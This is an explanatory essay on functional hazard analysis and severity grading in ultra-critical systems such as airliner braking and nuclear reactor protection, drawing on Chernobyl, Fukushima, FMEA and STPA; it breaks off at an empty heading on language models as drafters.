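# Functional hazard analysis and severity classification in systems that must not fail catastrophically

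## Background: functions, failures and ultra-critical systems

Functional hazard analysis (FHA) is a safety engineering method in which engineers list a system's functions, identify how each could fail, and grade each failure by the harm it would cause. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and how much evidence the builders must produce before the system enters service. In aviation documents, the method is called functional hazard assessment. Nuclear engineers also reason from functions but use different terms.

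Engineers do the analysis early, before much of the hardware exists. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in the United States. Its current guidance for large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advises engineers to look for weak points in how the aircraft operates and to leave the details of implementation for later. This makes sense at the level of the whole aircraft, because losing the brakes on landing is equally bad whether they are hydraulic or electric.

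### Functions, hazards, failures and failure conditions

The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982), an ancestor of today's guidance, defines a function as "each particular purpose performed by a system, subsystem, unit or part". One function of an airliner is to slow down on the ground. The wheel brakes provide much of the deceleration, helped by ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings after touchdown to reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. One function of a nuclear reactor is to stop its chain reaction, in which each uranium nucleus that splits releases neutrons that can split others. The plant does this by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons.

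A hazard is a potential source of harm, and it exists even when everything works. For example, a landing airliner must lose a great deal of speed before the runway ends, and a reactor core contains intensely radioactive material and produces enough heat to wreck itself. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe when that risk is below what society will tolerate.

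A failure is an event after which some part no longer works as intended. The FAA includes both loss of function and malfunction, so brakes that do not grip and brakes that grip during take-off have both failed. It does not count errors as failures, though an error may cause a failure. An error is a mistake by a person, such as a pilot, a mechanic or the engineer who wrote the requirements.

A failure condition is a state of the aircraft and the people in or near it that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to. The definition includes the phase of flight, the weather and other external conditions because they change the harm. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* gives the example of a car losing its anti-lock braking function, which may matter more on a wet or icy road. Some failures lead to no failure condition because they leave the aircraft as capable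 as before.

Aircraft brakes show why it matters which functions a failure affects. A US rule already requires that no single failure in the brake system more than double the distance the aircraft needs to stop under braking. The FAA therefore exempts those failures from its general safety analysis, adding that the circumstances vary too much for anyone to determine the failures' outcome or frequency. But the general analysis does apply if a break in a hydraulic brake line also keeps the ground spoilers from deploying, because the failure then affects a second function just when the aircraft most needs the spoilers to make up for the reduced braking.

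In the reactor, a single stuck control rod is a failure, but designers normally leave enough margin for the remaining rods to stop the reaction. If a shared fault holds all the rods out when the reactor must shut down, the reaction continues, which is a very serious failure condition.

Stopping the reaction is only part of keeping a reactor safe. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards for its member states, and its design requirements, the IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), oblige designers to secure three fundamental safety functions in every state of the plant:

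- control of reactivity, meaning control of the chain reaction;
- removal of heat from the reactor and from the store of used fuel;
- confinement of radioactive material, together with shielding and limits on releases.

The three functions depend on one another. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the chain reaction stops, so even a plant that has shut down correctly needs cooling. Without it, the fuel can overheat and damage the structures that confine the radioactive material.

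### Random failures, systematic faults and common causes

Parts wear, crack, corrode and burn out. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but records from many valves give an average failure rate that engineers can use in calculations. The FAA acknowledges that data on component failures are seldom precise enough for accurate estimates, so it states its limits as "on the order of" a number.

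A systematic fault is an error in the requirements, design or software, so every copy of the product has it. For example, braking software might allow braking only when both main wheels carry weight, because its developers never considered a crosswind landing on one wheel. The software does not wear out and usually works, but it would fail in that landing on any aircraft of the type. Average failure rates for worn-out valves do not help predict how often such landings happen. In 1982 the FAA noted that digital equipment had drawn attention to mistakes in specifications and especially in computer programs. A learned component, such as a neural network fitted to data, can have systematic faults too, and there may be no written specification to check it against.

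The distinction matters because the usual remedy for random failure is a spare. Suppose one channel of a shutdown system fails one time in 1,000. If either of two such channels can do the job and their failures are independent, both fail one time in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Two copies of the same faulty program fail together, so their failures are not independent.

Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate parts fail from one shared cause. Software is one source, and the FAA lists others, including fluid leaking onto equipment, a local fire, loss of a power supply, a maintenance mistake and a sensor that feeds several systems. Even if only one in twenty of each channel's failures comes from a cause that disables both, the pair fails on about one occasion in 20,000, some fifty times as often as the product of the two channels' failure probabilities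 suggested. The FAA therefore counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

### Failure per hour and failure on demand

Flight controls work throughout a flight, so the natural measure is how often they fail per hour. The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur in the operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. For example, a fleet of 500 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours will fly 30 million hours in total. If engineers predict three occurrences over those hours, the rate is 3 ÷ 30,000,000, or one in ten million per flight hour. The limit for the worst class of failure condition is a hundred times lower, on the order of one in a billion per flight hour.

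A reactor's emergency shutdown system rarely has to act, so its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when needed, is more informative than its hourly failure rate. If a plant needs an emergency shutdown once a year and the system fails on one demand in 10,000, one failed shutdown is expected in 10,000 years of operation. Across 400 such plants, one is expected about every 25 years.

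The two measures are connected because idle equipment can break without anyone noticing, which the FAA calls a latent failure. If a relay breaks once in a million hours on average and technicians test it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already broken just before a test is about 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or one in 1,000. Averaged over the whole interval, the chance is half that, one in 2,000, which is the relay's probability of failure on demand if demands come at random times. Testing ten times as often makes this probability ten times smaller. The FAA uses the same product of failure rate and exposure time for latent failures that could contribute to a disaster and that designers cannot practically eliminate. Keeping the product at or below one in 1,000 is one accepted way to show that designers have limited such a failure enough.

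Braking on landing falls somewhere between the two cases, since an airliner flies for hours but needs its wheel brakes only briefly. On a ten-hour flight, a manufacturer could make the risk look ten times smaller by averaging it over the whole flight. The FAA prevents this by having manufacturers calculate the probability per flight for a failure condition tied to one phase of flight, then divide it by one hour, however long the flight lasts.

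### Defence in depth

Reactor designers assume that each protection will sometimes fail, and they put another behind it. This is defence in depth. In its oldest form it means physical barriers between the radioactive material and the public: the solid fuel itself, the metal cladding around the fuel, the sealed boundary of the cooling system, and the containment building. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) sets out the wider modern form, with five successive levels of protection for those barriers:

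1. Prevent abnormal operation, through sound design and high-quality construction.
2. Detect failures and bring abnormal operation back under control.
3. Control accidents with dedicated safety systems, before the fuel suffers serious damage.
4. If the core melts all the same, limit the accident and keep the containment intact.
5. Reduce the harm from any large release through emergency plans on and off the site.

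(Countries differ over where level 3 ends and level 4 begins.)

The levels protect people only to the extent that they are independent. If the pumps at level 3 and the equipment at level 4 draw on the same power supply, a single loss of power can disable both, so they are not two independent levels. The IAEA asks for independence "to the extent reasonably practicable", particularly between levels 3 and 4. How much is practicable is open to argument in any real plant, since all the equipment stands on one site and is exposed to the same earthquake or flood.

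Traditional defence in depth does not use probabilities. Designers postulate a failure and provide for it, however unlikely, and probabilistic analysis supplements this approach. Aviation's fail-safe design concept is similar. The FAA tells manufacturers to assume that any single element will fail during any one flight, regardless of its probability, and to ensure that the result is not catastrophic. Spare systems, physical separation, crew warnings and safety margins help to meet this requirement, but the FAA observes that one such technique alone is seldom enough.

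### Which systems are ultra-critical

Many systems can hurt people when they fail. The National Academies list safety-critical systems in a dozen fields, including traffic lights and hospital ventilators. A much smaller group of systems is ultra-critical, which means that their worst failure is so harmful that it should not happen even once in the life of the whole fleet. The standard examples are aircraft flight controls, reactor protection systems and railway signalling.

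In each of them, one failure can kill many people who cannot protect themselves. Many copies also run for decades, so even a tiny chance of failure per hour adds up, as it did for the 400 reactors above. The tolerable failure rate is so low that engineers cannot wait for accidents to find out whether they have met it. In commercial aviation, for example, the National Academies quote an industry figure of 0.11 for the fatality risk per million jet flights in 2022. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The figure covers accidents from every cause, and failures of aircraft systems can account for only some of them.

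Railway signals, nuclear reactors and aircraft differ in how readily they can reach a safe state after a failure. A failed railway signal can turn red and stop the trains. A reactor can stop its chain reaction but must still cool its fuel. An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop, so its controls must keep working until it lands.

### The order of the work, and where it came from

Engineers first find the failure conditions. They grade each one by its effects, from no safety effect to catastrophic, and the grade sets a target for how rare the condition must be. They design the system to meet the target and then show, by analysis, tests and experience, that it does. The regulator then decides whether to accept their case. In practice, engineers repeat these steps, because a design change can create new failure conditions.

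According to *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, a paper by Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues from NASA's Ames Research Center, the results of an FHA supply the high-level safety requirements, give later analyses their starting points, and determine how rigorously each function must be checked. If engineers miss a hazard at this early stage, they may specify the wrong requirements, and the finished aircraft can pass rigorous tests and still be unsafe.

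FHA developed because the "single fault" criterion, by which the FAA had judged aircraft systems for years, became inadequate as systems grew more complex and performed more critical functions. In 1970 the FAA revised its rules to cover multiple faults, including simultaneous losses in separate systems. British regulators had sorted hazards by severity for the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s and set a permitted probability for most of the categories. The FAA largely adopted the British scheme in its 1982 guidance, which also contained the core of FHA, a top-down examination of how critical each function was, under names such as "preliminary hazard analysis" and "criticality assessment". The FAA (1988) later explained that it had turned to structured methods because failures and harmful interactions were difficult to assess in increasingly integrated systems.

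Two documents now describe the practice for large civil aircraft. The first is *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (ARP4761A), which SAE International, an engineering standards body, published in December 2023 as a revision of its December 1996 document. The guidelines, whose European equivalent is ED-135, do not cover security threats or the assessment of aircraft already in service. The second is the FAA's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, issued in August 2024 to replace the 1988 version. It accepts the SAE methods when engineers apply them correctly. Manufacturers may propose other methods to the FAA, but they must comply with the safety rule behind the circular whichever method they choose.

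## Why a reactor must not fail catastrophically

### Decay heat

A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown. This decay heat comes from fission products, the smaller atoms left behind when uranium nuclei split. Many of these atoms are radioactive and release energy as they decay, and control rods cannot stop that decay.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts this heat at roughly 7% of the reactor's earlier power immediately after shutdown, about 2% after an hour and 1% after a day. Touran (2011), a reactor engineer, gives slightly lower figures of 6–7% at first and less than 1% within a day. These are percentages of the reactor's heat output, which is about three times its electrical output. A large plant that supplies 1,000 megawatts (MW) of electricity therefore produces about 3,000 MW of heat in operation. It still produces about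 210 MW of heat just after shutdown, 60 MW an hour later and 30 MW the next day.

Thirty megawatts of heat can boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour. Without cooling, the fuel eventually melts, according to *Calculation Of Decay Heat*, a training text. Used fuel needs cooling for the same reason after operators remove it from the reactor.

Decay heat makes a reactor hard to keep safe, but the requirement that it never fail catastrophically also depends on how much harm a large reactor's failure would cause. Decay heat alone does not explain why failure would be a catastrophe, since a small research reactor also produces it and may lose it to a pool of water without pumps.

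### The harm from Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 26 April 1986, Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test and released large amounts of radioactive material for ten days. Two decades later, the Chernobyl Forum, made up of eight international organisations and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, reviewed the damage in *Chernobyl's Legacy*. The authorities evacuated 116,000 people in 1986 and relocated another 220,000 in later years. More than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe, about the area of Great Britain, received enough caesium-137 to count as contaminated. Most of that land is now safe to live on, but the three countries took about 7,800 square kilometres of farmland out of use and stopped timber production in 6,900 square kilometres of forest.

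Caesium-137 loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, so about 40% remains after 40 years. The Standard's *Chernobyl, 40 years since disaster* (2026) describes more than 2,200 square kilometres of Ukraine and 2,600 of Belarus as effectively uninhabitable. The ruined reactor also still needs protection. In February 2025 a drone damaged the $2.1 billion shelter over it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl, 40 years later* (2026). Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The Straits Times' *Ukraine marks 40th anniversary of Chernobyl disaster under cloud of war* (2026) puts the cost of repairs at €500 million or more. Donors had provided 278 million by November 2026, according to Teraz.sk's *Na opravu krytu reaktora v Černobyli sa zatiaľ vyzbieralo 278 miliónov* (2026).

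The number of deaths is much harder to establish. Doctors diagnosed acute radiation sickness in 134 emergency workers, and 28 of them died of it in 1986. WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005) directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to radiation by mid-2005. The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, counted more than 6,000 thyroid cancers by 2005 among people exposed as children or adolescents, 15 of them fatal. The UN Information Service's *New Report on Health Effects due to Radiation from the Chernobyl Accident* (2011) attributes a substantial portion of these cases to contaminated milk.

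Nobody can count the other cancer deaths, because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other. Researchers estimate the dose people received and multiply it by a risk derived from other groups, chiefly survivors of the atomic bombs. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, 2018) sets out three such projections, the newest of them from 2006. The doses are in millisieverts (mSv), and an average European receives about 20 mSv from natural sources in 20 years.

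| Population | Number of people | Average dose from Chernobyl | Predicted cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated zones | 600,000 | 66 mSv | 4,000 |
| The same groups plus residents of other contaminated areas | about 6 million | 14 mSv | 9,000 |
| Europe | about 570 million | 0.5 mSv | 16,000 |

The three totals differ mostly because they cover different groups of people, though they are often mistaken for rival estimates. The last is very uncertain, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000.

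Critics of nuclear power arrive at higher totals. The *TORCH other Chernobyl report*, from the anti-nuclear group WISE International, gives an estimate of 40,000 fatal cancers across Europe. This is a total dose of 400,000 person-sieverts (the average dose in sieverts times the number of people) multiplied by 0.1 deaths per person-sievert. The European dose in the table is about 285,000 person-sieverts, so 16,000 deaths imply a risk of a little over 0.05 deaths per person-sievert. Most of the gap comes from the assumed risk per unit of dose, and the rest from the dose itself. Greenpeace's 2006 estimate was close to 100,000.

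All these projections for Europe assume that even a tiny dose carries a proportionate risk, which scientists dispute. UNSCEAR declined to project a total for people who received low doses because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable. Cardis and colleagues think national cancer statistics will probably never show the effect, because it is so small compared with the hundreds of millions of cancers from other causes.

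The cost is uncertain too, partly because Soviet prices were not market prices. Government estimates from the 1990s put the cost at hundreds of billions of dollars over two decades, and Belarus alone estimated its losses at $235 billion over 30 years. Belarus spent 22.3% of its national budget on the consequences in 1991 and still spent 6.1% in 2002.

The Fukushima accident of 2011 caused much less radiation injury. Japan evacuated more than 100,000 people, and parts of the nearby towns stayed closed for over a decade. UNSCEAR has not attributed any deaths among the public to radiation, but the evacuation killed frail hospital patients and elderly people. The Japanese government has estimated the cost at more than 20 trillion yen.

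A catastrophic reactor failure can force large numbers of people from their homes, close land for decades and cost enough to strain a national budget. These are stronger reasons to put reactors in a class of their own than confirmed deaths, since a single airliner crash can kill several hundred people.

### Learning from disasters, and the Fukushima sequence

Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules. The nuclear industry can learn from small failures and near misses in the same way, but a series of accidents like Chernobyl would be unacceptable. Studying one disaster also does little to prevent the next if the next happens differently. At Chernobyl, the operators lost control of the chain reaction, which the IAEA blamed on serious flaws in the reactor and its shutdown system and on breaches of operating procedures. At Fukushima,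 25 years later, the chain reaction stopped as intended, but the plant lost its cooling.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the northeast coast of Japan. Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were running, and their control rods went in automatically. The earthquake also cut the site off from the electricity grid. The damage included a collapsed pylon on one of the supply lines, shown in course slides from Tokai University (2025). Emergency diesel generators started and kept the cooling systems running.

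Less than an hour later, a tsunami came over the 10-metre seawall and flooded the site. The water disabled basement generators, switchboards that distributed their power, and pumps that carried heat to the sea. It also reached batteries that operators needed for instruments and valves. NucNet's *IAEA Fukushima Report* explains that the loss of both grid and on-site power left the three reactors and the used-fuel pools without their normal cooling.

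The reactors still had some cooling equipment that could work without mains power. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which turns the reactor's steam back into water without a pump. Narabayashi, in *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter*, argues that the accident would have ended soon if this condenser had kept operating, but the loss of battery power left its valves closed or out of the operators' control. Units 2 and 3 had pumps driven by the reactor's own steam, and Narabayashi says these also eventually stopped because of the loss of batteries.

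The water around the fuel then boiled away. Operators tried to inject more, but heat and pressure in the containments delayed them for too long, and the fuel in all three reactors melted. Its hot metal cladding reacted with steam to produce hydrogen. Heat damaged the containment seals, so hydrogen and radioactive material leaked out. The hydrogen then exploded and wrecked several reactor buildings.

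This was a common-cause failure. The plant had spare generators, spare pumps and several levels of defence, but one flood disabled equipment at levels 3 and 4 together.

The IAEA's investigators also attributed the accident partly to plant operators in Japan, who had assumed that one on this scale was "simply unthinkable". Neither regulators nor the government challenged them, according to NucNet's *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was Simply Unthinkable Says IAEA Fukushima Report*. The IAEA warned that some of the factors behind the accident were not unique to Japan.

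Regulators learned from Fukushima, where three reactor cores melted. The IAEA now requires new plants to have features that let crews use portable equipment to restore power and cooling. It also asks for safety margins against natural hazards worse than those the plant was designed for. These changes address extreme floods and earthquakes.

### What "never" can mean

No analysis can show that the probability of a disaster is zero. Suppose each of 400 reactors has a one-in-a-million chance per year of a large radioactive release. Over 60 years they would accumulate 24,000 reactor-years, and the chance of at least one release would be about 2.4%. In practice, "must not fail catastrophically" means that the chance of such a failure is very small across the whole fleet and that engineers have good reasons to believe the figure.

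The IAEA calls this "practical elimination". *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, its 2024 guide written mainly for new water-cooled plants, reserves the term for sequences of events that could cause an early or large release and that designers have no reasonably practicable way to mitigate. An early release is one that would probably happen before evacuation and other protective measures could work. A large release is one that measures limited in time and area could not deal with. Candidates include a burst reactor vessel, a hydrogen explosion that breaks the containment, and a core melt while the containment is open.

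Even with practical elimination, designers must still assume that the core can melt and provide for it, and the authorities must prepare emergency plans.

The IAEA prefers designers to show that the sequence is physically impossible. The proof must rest on the laws of nature and may not depend on operators or on components that have to act. For instance, if a core's physics makes its power fall as it heats up, designers may be able to rule out some kinds of runaway reaction. The IAEA accepts that such proofs are possible only in very specific cases.

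If an accident sequence cannot be made physically impossible, designers must show "with a high level of confidence" that it is extremely unlikely. This requires engineering evidence that the protections are robust and independent, not only a low calculated probability. Designers must also consider further reasonably practicable improvements, even after meeting a numerical target. No backup could contain a burst reactor vessel, so the safety argument depends on the quality of the vessel's design, manufacture and inspection throughout its life.

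Confidence in a calculated probability matters as well as the probability itself. Suppose engineers calculate a frequency of catastrophic failure of one in a million per year, but there is a 1% chance that they have overlooked something and the true figure is one in 1,000. That possibility alone contributes one in 100,000 per year (1/100 × 1/1,000), ten times the calculated frequency. Calculating pump failures more precisely would not help if the mistake concerned the height of a flood. When engineers cannot say with confidence how often a natural hazard of a given size will occur, the IAEA recommends adding a margin to the design level.

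The IAEA gives no numerical definition of an early or large release, and countries define these terms differently. Two regulators could therefore both require practical elimination of such releases, yet one could accept a plant that the other would reject.

### Objections to an absolute rule

British safety law instead requires people who create a risk to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could leave out a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. Suppose a reactor accident would cost £100 billion, and a new pump would reduce its probability by one in 100,000 per year for 50 years. The pump would prevent £50 million of expected loss. The owner should clearly buy it for £10 million, but could reasonably refuse at £5 billion, a hundred times the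 benefit.

ALARP directs money to where it prevents the most harm. However, the calculation needs a value for the harm and a probability for the accident, and the Chernobyl estimates and the Fukushima flood show how wrong either can be. The IAEA's approach includes much of ALARP, since it repeatedly applies the test of what is reasonably practicable. But under ALARP, cost alone could justify leaving one of the worst accident sequences possible, whereas the IAEA requires the designer of a new plant to eliminate it in practice.

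Other critics argue that very strict rules make nuclear power so expensive that countries burn more coal. Even when coal plants operate normally, their air pollution kills people, and comparisons generally find that coal causes far more deaths per unit of electricity than nuclear power, even with Chernobyl included. Excessive caution can also do harm after an accident. The Chernobyl Forum concluded that governments had drawn contaminated zones very cautiously and kept some restrictions long after they were useful. It called the effect on mental health the accident's largest public health problem and found that people who stayed in their villages coped better psychologically than those who were resettled.

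This is a good argument for counting the harm that a safety rule causes, but it is not enough to decide which precautions to drop. Early evacuation of the area around Chernobyl, for example, substantially reduced people's radiation doses. How strong the argument is also depends on what would replace the reactor.

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a more fundamental objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Small failures in these systems combine in ways that nobody foresaw, which he called interactive complexity, and one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene, which he called tight coupling. His main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open while a control-room light suggested that it had closed. The operators misread the situation and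 reduced the cooling water, and part of the core melted. Perrow added that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity, and concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

The Fukushima accident supports his view only in part. The loss of cooling spread quickly from one system to the next, but it began with a flood that engineers could have foreseen.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, encouraged people to report mistakes, and let whoever knew most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could stop flight operations.

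Their work shows that good organisation can prevent many accidents in systems that Perrow considered dangerous. It cannot show that the worst accident will never happen, because the researchers observed each organisation for only a few years. Over that time, a plant with a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster per year would look as safe as one with a one-in-a-million chance.

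## Listing the functions and the ways they can fail

Engineers record an FHA on a worksheet with one row for each failure condition. Each row names a function, a way it can fail, the phase of operation and the effects. Before filling in the worksheet, they describe the system and how its functions interact, which is the first step in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025).

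### Filling in the worksheet

Analysts start with broad functions and divide them into narrower ones. In its worked example, the UK Ministry of Defence lists six broad functions for an aircraft: control thrust, control the flight path, determine orientation, determine heading and position, control the aircraft on the ground, and control the cabin environment. Controlling the aircraft on the ground includes the narrower function of slowing it down.

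Each function should be described by its purpose, without naming equipment. For example, "Slow the aircraft on the ground" is a better entry than "Apply hydraulic pressure to the wheel brakes", which steers analysts towards hydraulic faults and away from the spoilers. *Functional Hazard Assessment*, a EUROCONTROL manual for air traffic systems, places this step before designers decide whether equipment, a procedure or a person will perform each function, and they use the results to help make that decision.

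For each function, analysts ask a fixed set of questions. For slowing down on the ground, they might be:

- Total loss: what happens if the aircraft cannot slow down at all?
- Partial loss: what if it slows less than it should?
- Wrong output: what if the left wheels brake harder than the right?
- Unwanted action: what if the brakes grip during take-off?
- Failure without warning: what if the crew learns of any of these only when it needs the brakes?

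Analysts use different lists of questions to find the ways a function can fail. The UK Ministry of Defence adds actions at the wrong time, human error, and harm from a function working normally, such as a radar that irradiates a technician standing in its beam. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), which covers driverless vehicles in a depot, identifies eight hazards using four prompts: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent.

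Analysts then repeat the questions for each phase of operation. Losing the brakes matters during landing, taxiing and a rejected take-off, when the crew abandons a take-off at speed, but it has no immediate effect in cruise. In the depot, the analysts separated speeds below 10 miles per hour from speeds of 10–25 miles per hour, at which a collision could kill. They also separated areas closed to pedestrians from areas open to them.

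The analysis lists each failure's effects on the vehicle, the people in and around it, and the operators. The FAA tells manufacturers to consider ground crew too, since a door or thrust reverser that moves unexpectedly can injure a mechanic beside a parked aircraft. The entry for operators often contains an assumption about what they will notice and how quickly they will act. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to put more emphasis on having manufacturers document pilots' response times to failures.

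The table below follows the Ministry's example for a total loss of the ability to slow down. The next section explains the grades.

| Phase | Does the crew know beforehand? | Effect | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing or rejected take-off | No | The aircraft runs off the end of the runway at high speed | Catastrophic |
| Taxi | No | The aircraft hits a terminal, vehicle or another aircraft at low speed | Major |
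| Landing | Yes | The crew chooses a more suitable airport, alerts the emergency services and prepares the occupants for an overrun | Hazardous |
| Taxi | Yes | The crew steers clear of obstacles | No safety effect |

(The Ministry's sheet labels all four rows "unannunciated", the aviation term for a failure without warning. The last two effects make sense only if the crew knows, so the label is probably a slip.)

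Loss of braking receives four different severity grades, depending on the phase and whether the crew knows about it. Warning the crew is therefore also a safety function and needs its own rows on the worksheet.

The same questions apply to a reactor trip, the automatic emergency shutdown that occurs when the plant crosses a safety limit. In the first three rows below, the pumps that cool the core have stopped while the reactor is at full power.

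| Failure | Effect on the plant | Effect on people and operators |
|---|---|---|
| The trip does not act | The chain reaction continues, and the fuel and coolant overheat | Operators must quickly stop the reaction another way; if the barriers also fail, radioactive material can reach the public |
| The trip acts late | The reaction stops, but some fuel may already be damaged | Radioactive material may enter the cooling system, and operators have a damaged core to manage |
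| The trip inserts only some of the rods | Power may fall too slowly or too little | Operators must work out which rods are stuck and may have to add a neutron-absorbing liquid |
| The trip acts when nobody needs it, in normal operation | The reaction stops, the grid loses the plant's output, and the plant must still remove decay heat | The public comes to no direct harm, but operators must carry out an unplanned shutdown |

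The first type of failure occurred at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey in February 1983, when the automatic trip failed because both of its circuit breakers stuck. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later.

Unneeded trips belong on the worksheet even though they leave the reactor in a safer state, because each one puts a demand on cooling equipment that might fail. Making the trip more sensitive to avoid the first two failures usually causes more unneeded trips.

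In the final step, analysts examine combinations of failures, which the EUROCONTROL manual requires in addition to examining single functions. There are too many to examine them all. A system with 50 functions has 1,225 pairs (50 × 49 ÷ 2). If each function can fail in four ways, each pair has 16 combinations, which makes 19,600 before counting phases or groups of three. Analysts therefore look first at functions that share equipment and at functions that compensate for each other's failures. The first row of the braking table is one such combination, a loss of braking together with a loss of warning.

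### Working up from the parts

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list a system's components rather than its functions, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects up through the system. An aircraft's brake valve, for example, might stick closed, stick open or leak. If it sticks closed, one wheel does not brake, the aircraft pulls to one side, and the pilot must correct with the rudder or the other brakes.

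FMEA needs a design, so it comes later than FHA, but it catches hazards that FHA tends to miss. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that functional analysis is poor at finding hazards that come from particular components or their location. For example, a failed part may emit electromagnetic interference that disrupts equipment next to it, which an analyst would not predict from a list of functions.

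In FMEA, engineers normally consider one failure at a time, so they can record many harmless valve faults and still overlook two faults that are dangerous together. Working down from functions shows them which outcomes matter, so they know what to look for among the parts. Aircraft makers therefore use both FMEA and functional analysis. The FAA has them look for failure conditions at the aeroplane, system and equipment levels, and they can use fault trees to connect the levels.

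### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in rain and a shifting wind. Its software allowed the ground spoilers to deploy only if both main landing gears carried enough weight or the wheels were spinning fast enough. The aircraft touched down on one side first, and its wheels slid over the wet runway without spinning up, so the spoilers stayed shut for about nine seconds. The software worked as specified, but the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

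FMEA helps little here because no component failed. FHA would list the right failure condition, loss of deceleration on landing, but would not reveal this cause. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, addresses such cases. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that engineers devised the older methods to predict accidents from isolated component failures, whereas many accidents now come from unsafe interactions between components that work correctly.

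STPA has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Next, they diagram who or what controls each process, including the commands and feedback. They then look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some circumstances. Finally, they ask why a controller might issue such a command, for example because its sensors give it false information.

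*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) sets out the four possibilities that analysts consider for every command:

- the controller does not give it;
- the controller gives it and this causes a hazard;
- the controller gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order;
- the command lasts too long or stops too soon.

The first three closely match the rows for the reactor trip. The fourth is easier to forget. For example, a command to open an emergency cooling valve might stop before the valve is fully open.

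In an STPA of the A320, analysts would ask when the computer might fail to command the spoilers during a landing. That would lead them to the rule about weight and wheel speed, and then to landings that the rule does not fit. They would still have to think of a one-sided touchdown on a wet runway themselves, and STPA cannot guarantee that they would.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, applied both methods to the same collision avoidance system for cars. Both methods found hazards of every type the study distinguished. FMEA found more component failures, while STPA found more software errors and slightly more interaction errors. The study covered only one system, and the counts depend partly on how finely analysts divide the hazards. The results are better evidence for using both methods than for replacing FMEA with STPA.

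### How an analysis ends up incomplete

Main functions are easy to remember, but the UK Ministry of Defence warns that the system's description may omit subsidiary ones, and the analysis will then miss their hazards. On many airliners, the fuel also cools the engine oil. If the list includes only "supply fuel to the engines", analysts may never ask what happens when the fuel is too warm to cool the oil. Tasks that people perform and warnings are also easy to leave out.

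Interactions are a bigger problem in digital systems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, addressed them in *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems* (RIL-1101), a document for its own reviewers. The NRC's office for new reactors had asked for help in December 2011 after running into difficulties in licensing reviews.

In an older control system, a reviewer can see the wires and pipes that connect two channels, but digital channels may depend on the same data, timing or computing resources without any visible connection. The NRC warns that such a link, if unrecognised, can undo the benefit of redundant, physically separated equipment. For example, two shutdown channels in separate rooms might both depend on one clock.

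The NRC also found that systematic faults cause more malfunctions in digital systems than physical breakdowns do. It uses the term "contributory hazards" for weaknesses in an engineering organisation, process or method that can harm a safety system, such as an ambiguous requirement. RIL-1101 includes groupthink among these hazards, because a team whose members are reluctant to disagree may approve a poor analysis. RIL-1101 leaves out probabilities, so reviewers can use it to judge how thorough an analysis is but not how often the system will fail.

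Analysis can also come too late. The EUROCONTROL manual says that design and assessment usually proceed in parallel. When engineers modify an existing system, practical constraints have often already determined who or what performs each function. Once a company has built the hardware, it has a strong incentive to add a warning or a procedure instead of changing the design. The manual also says that analysts should ideally assess the whole air navigation system but generally work on one subsystem at a time. They can then easily miss hazards that arise between subsystems.

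The manual's safeguards include recording every assumption, tracing each hazard to a function, and making the process repeatable by different analysts. These steps catch careless omissions, but they are less effective against a hazard that everyone in the field has overlooked, because a second team with the same training may overlook it too.

### Language models as drafters

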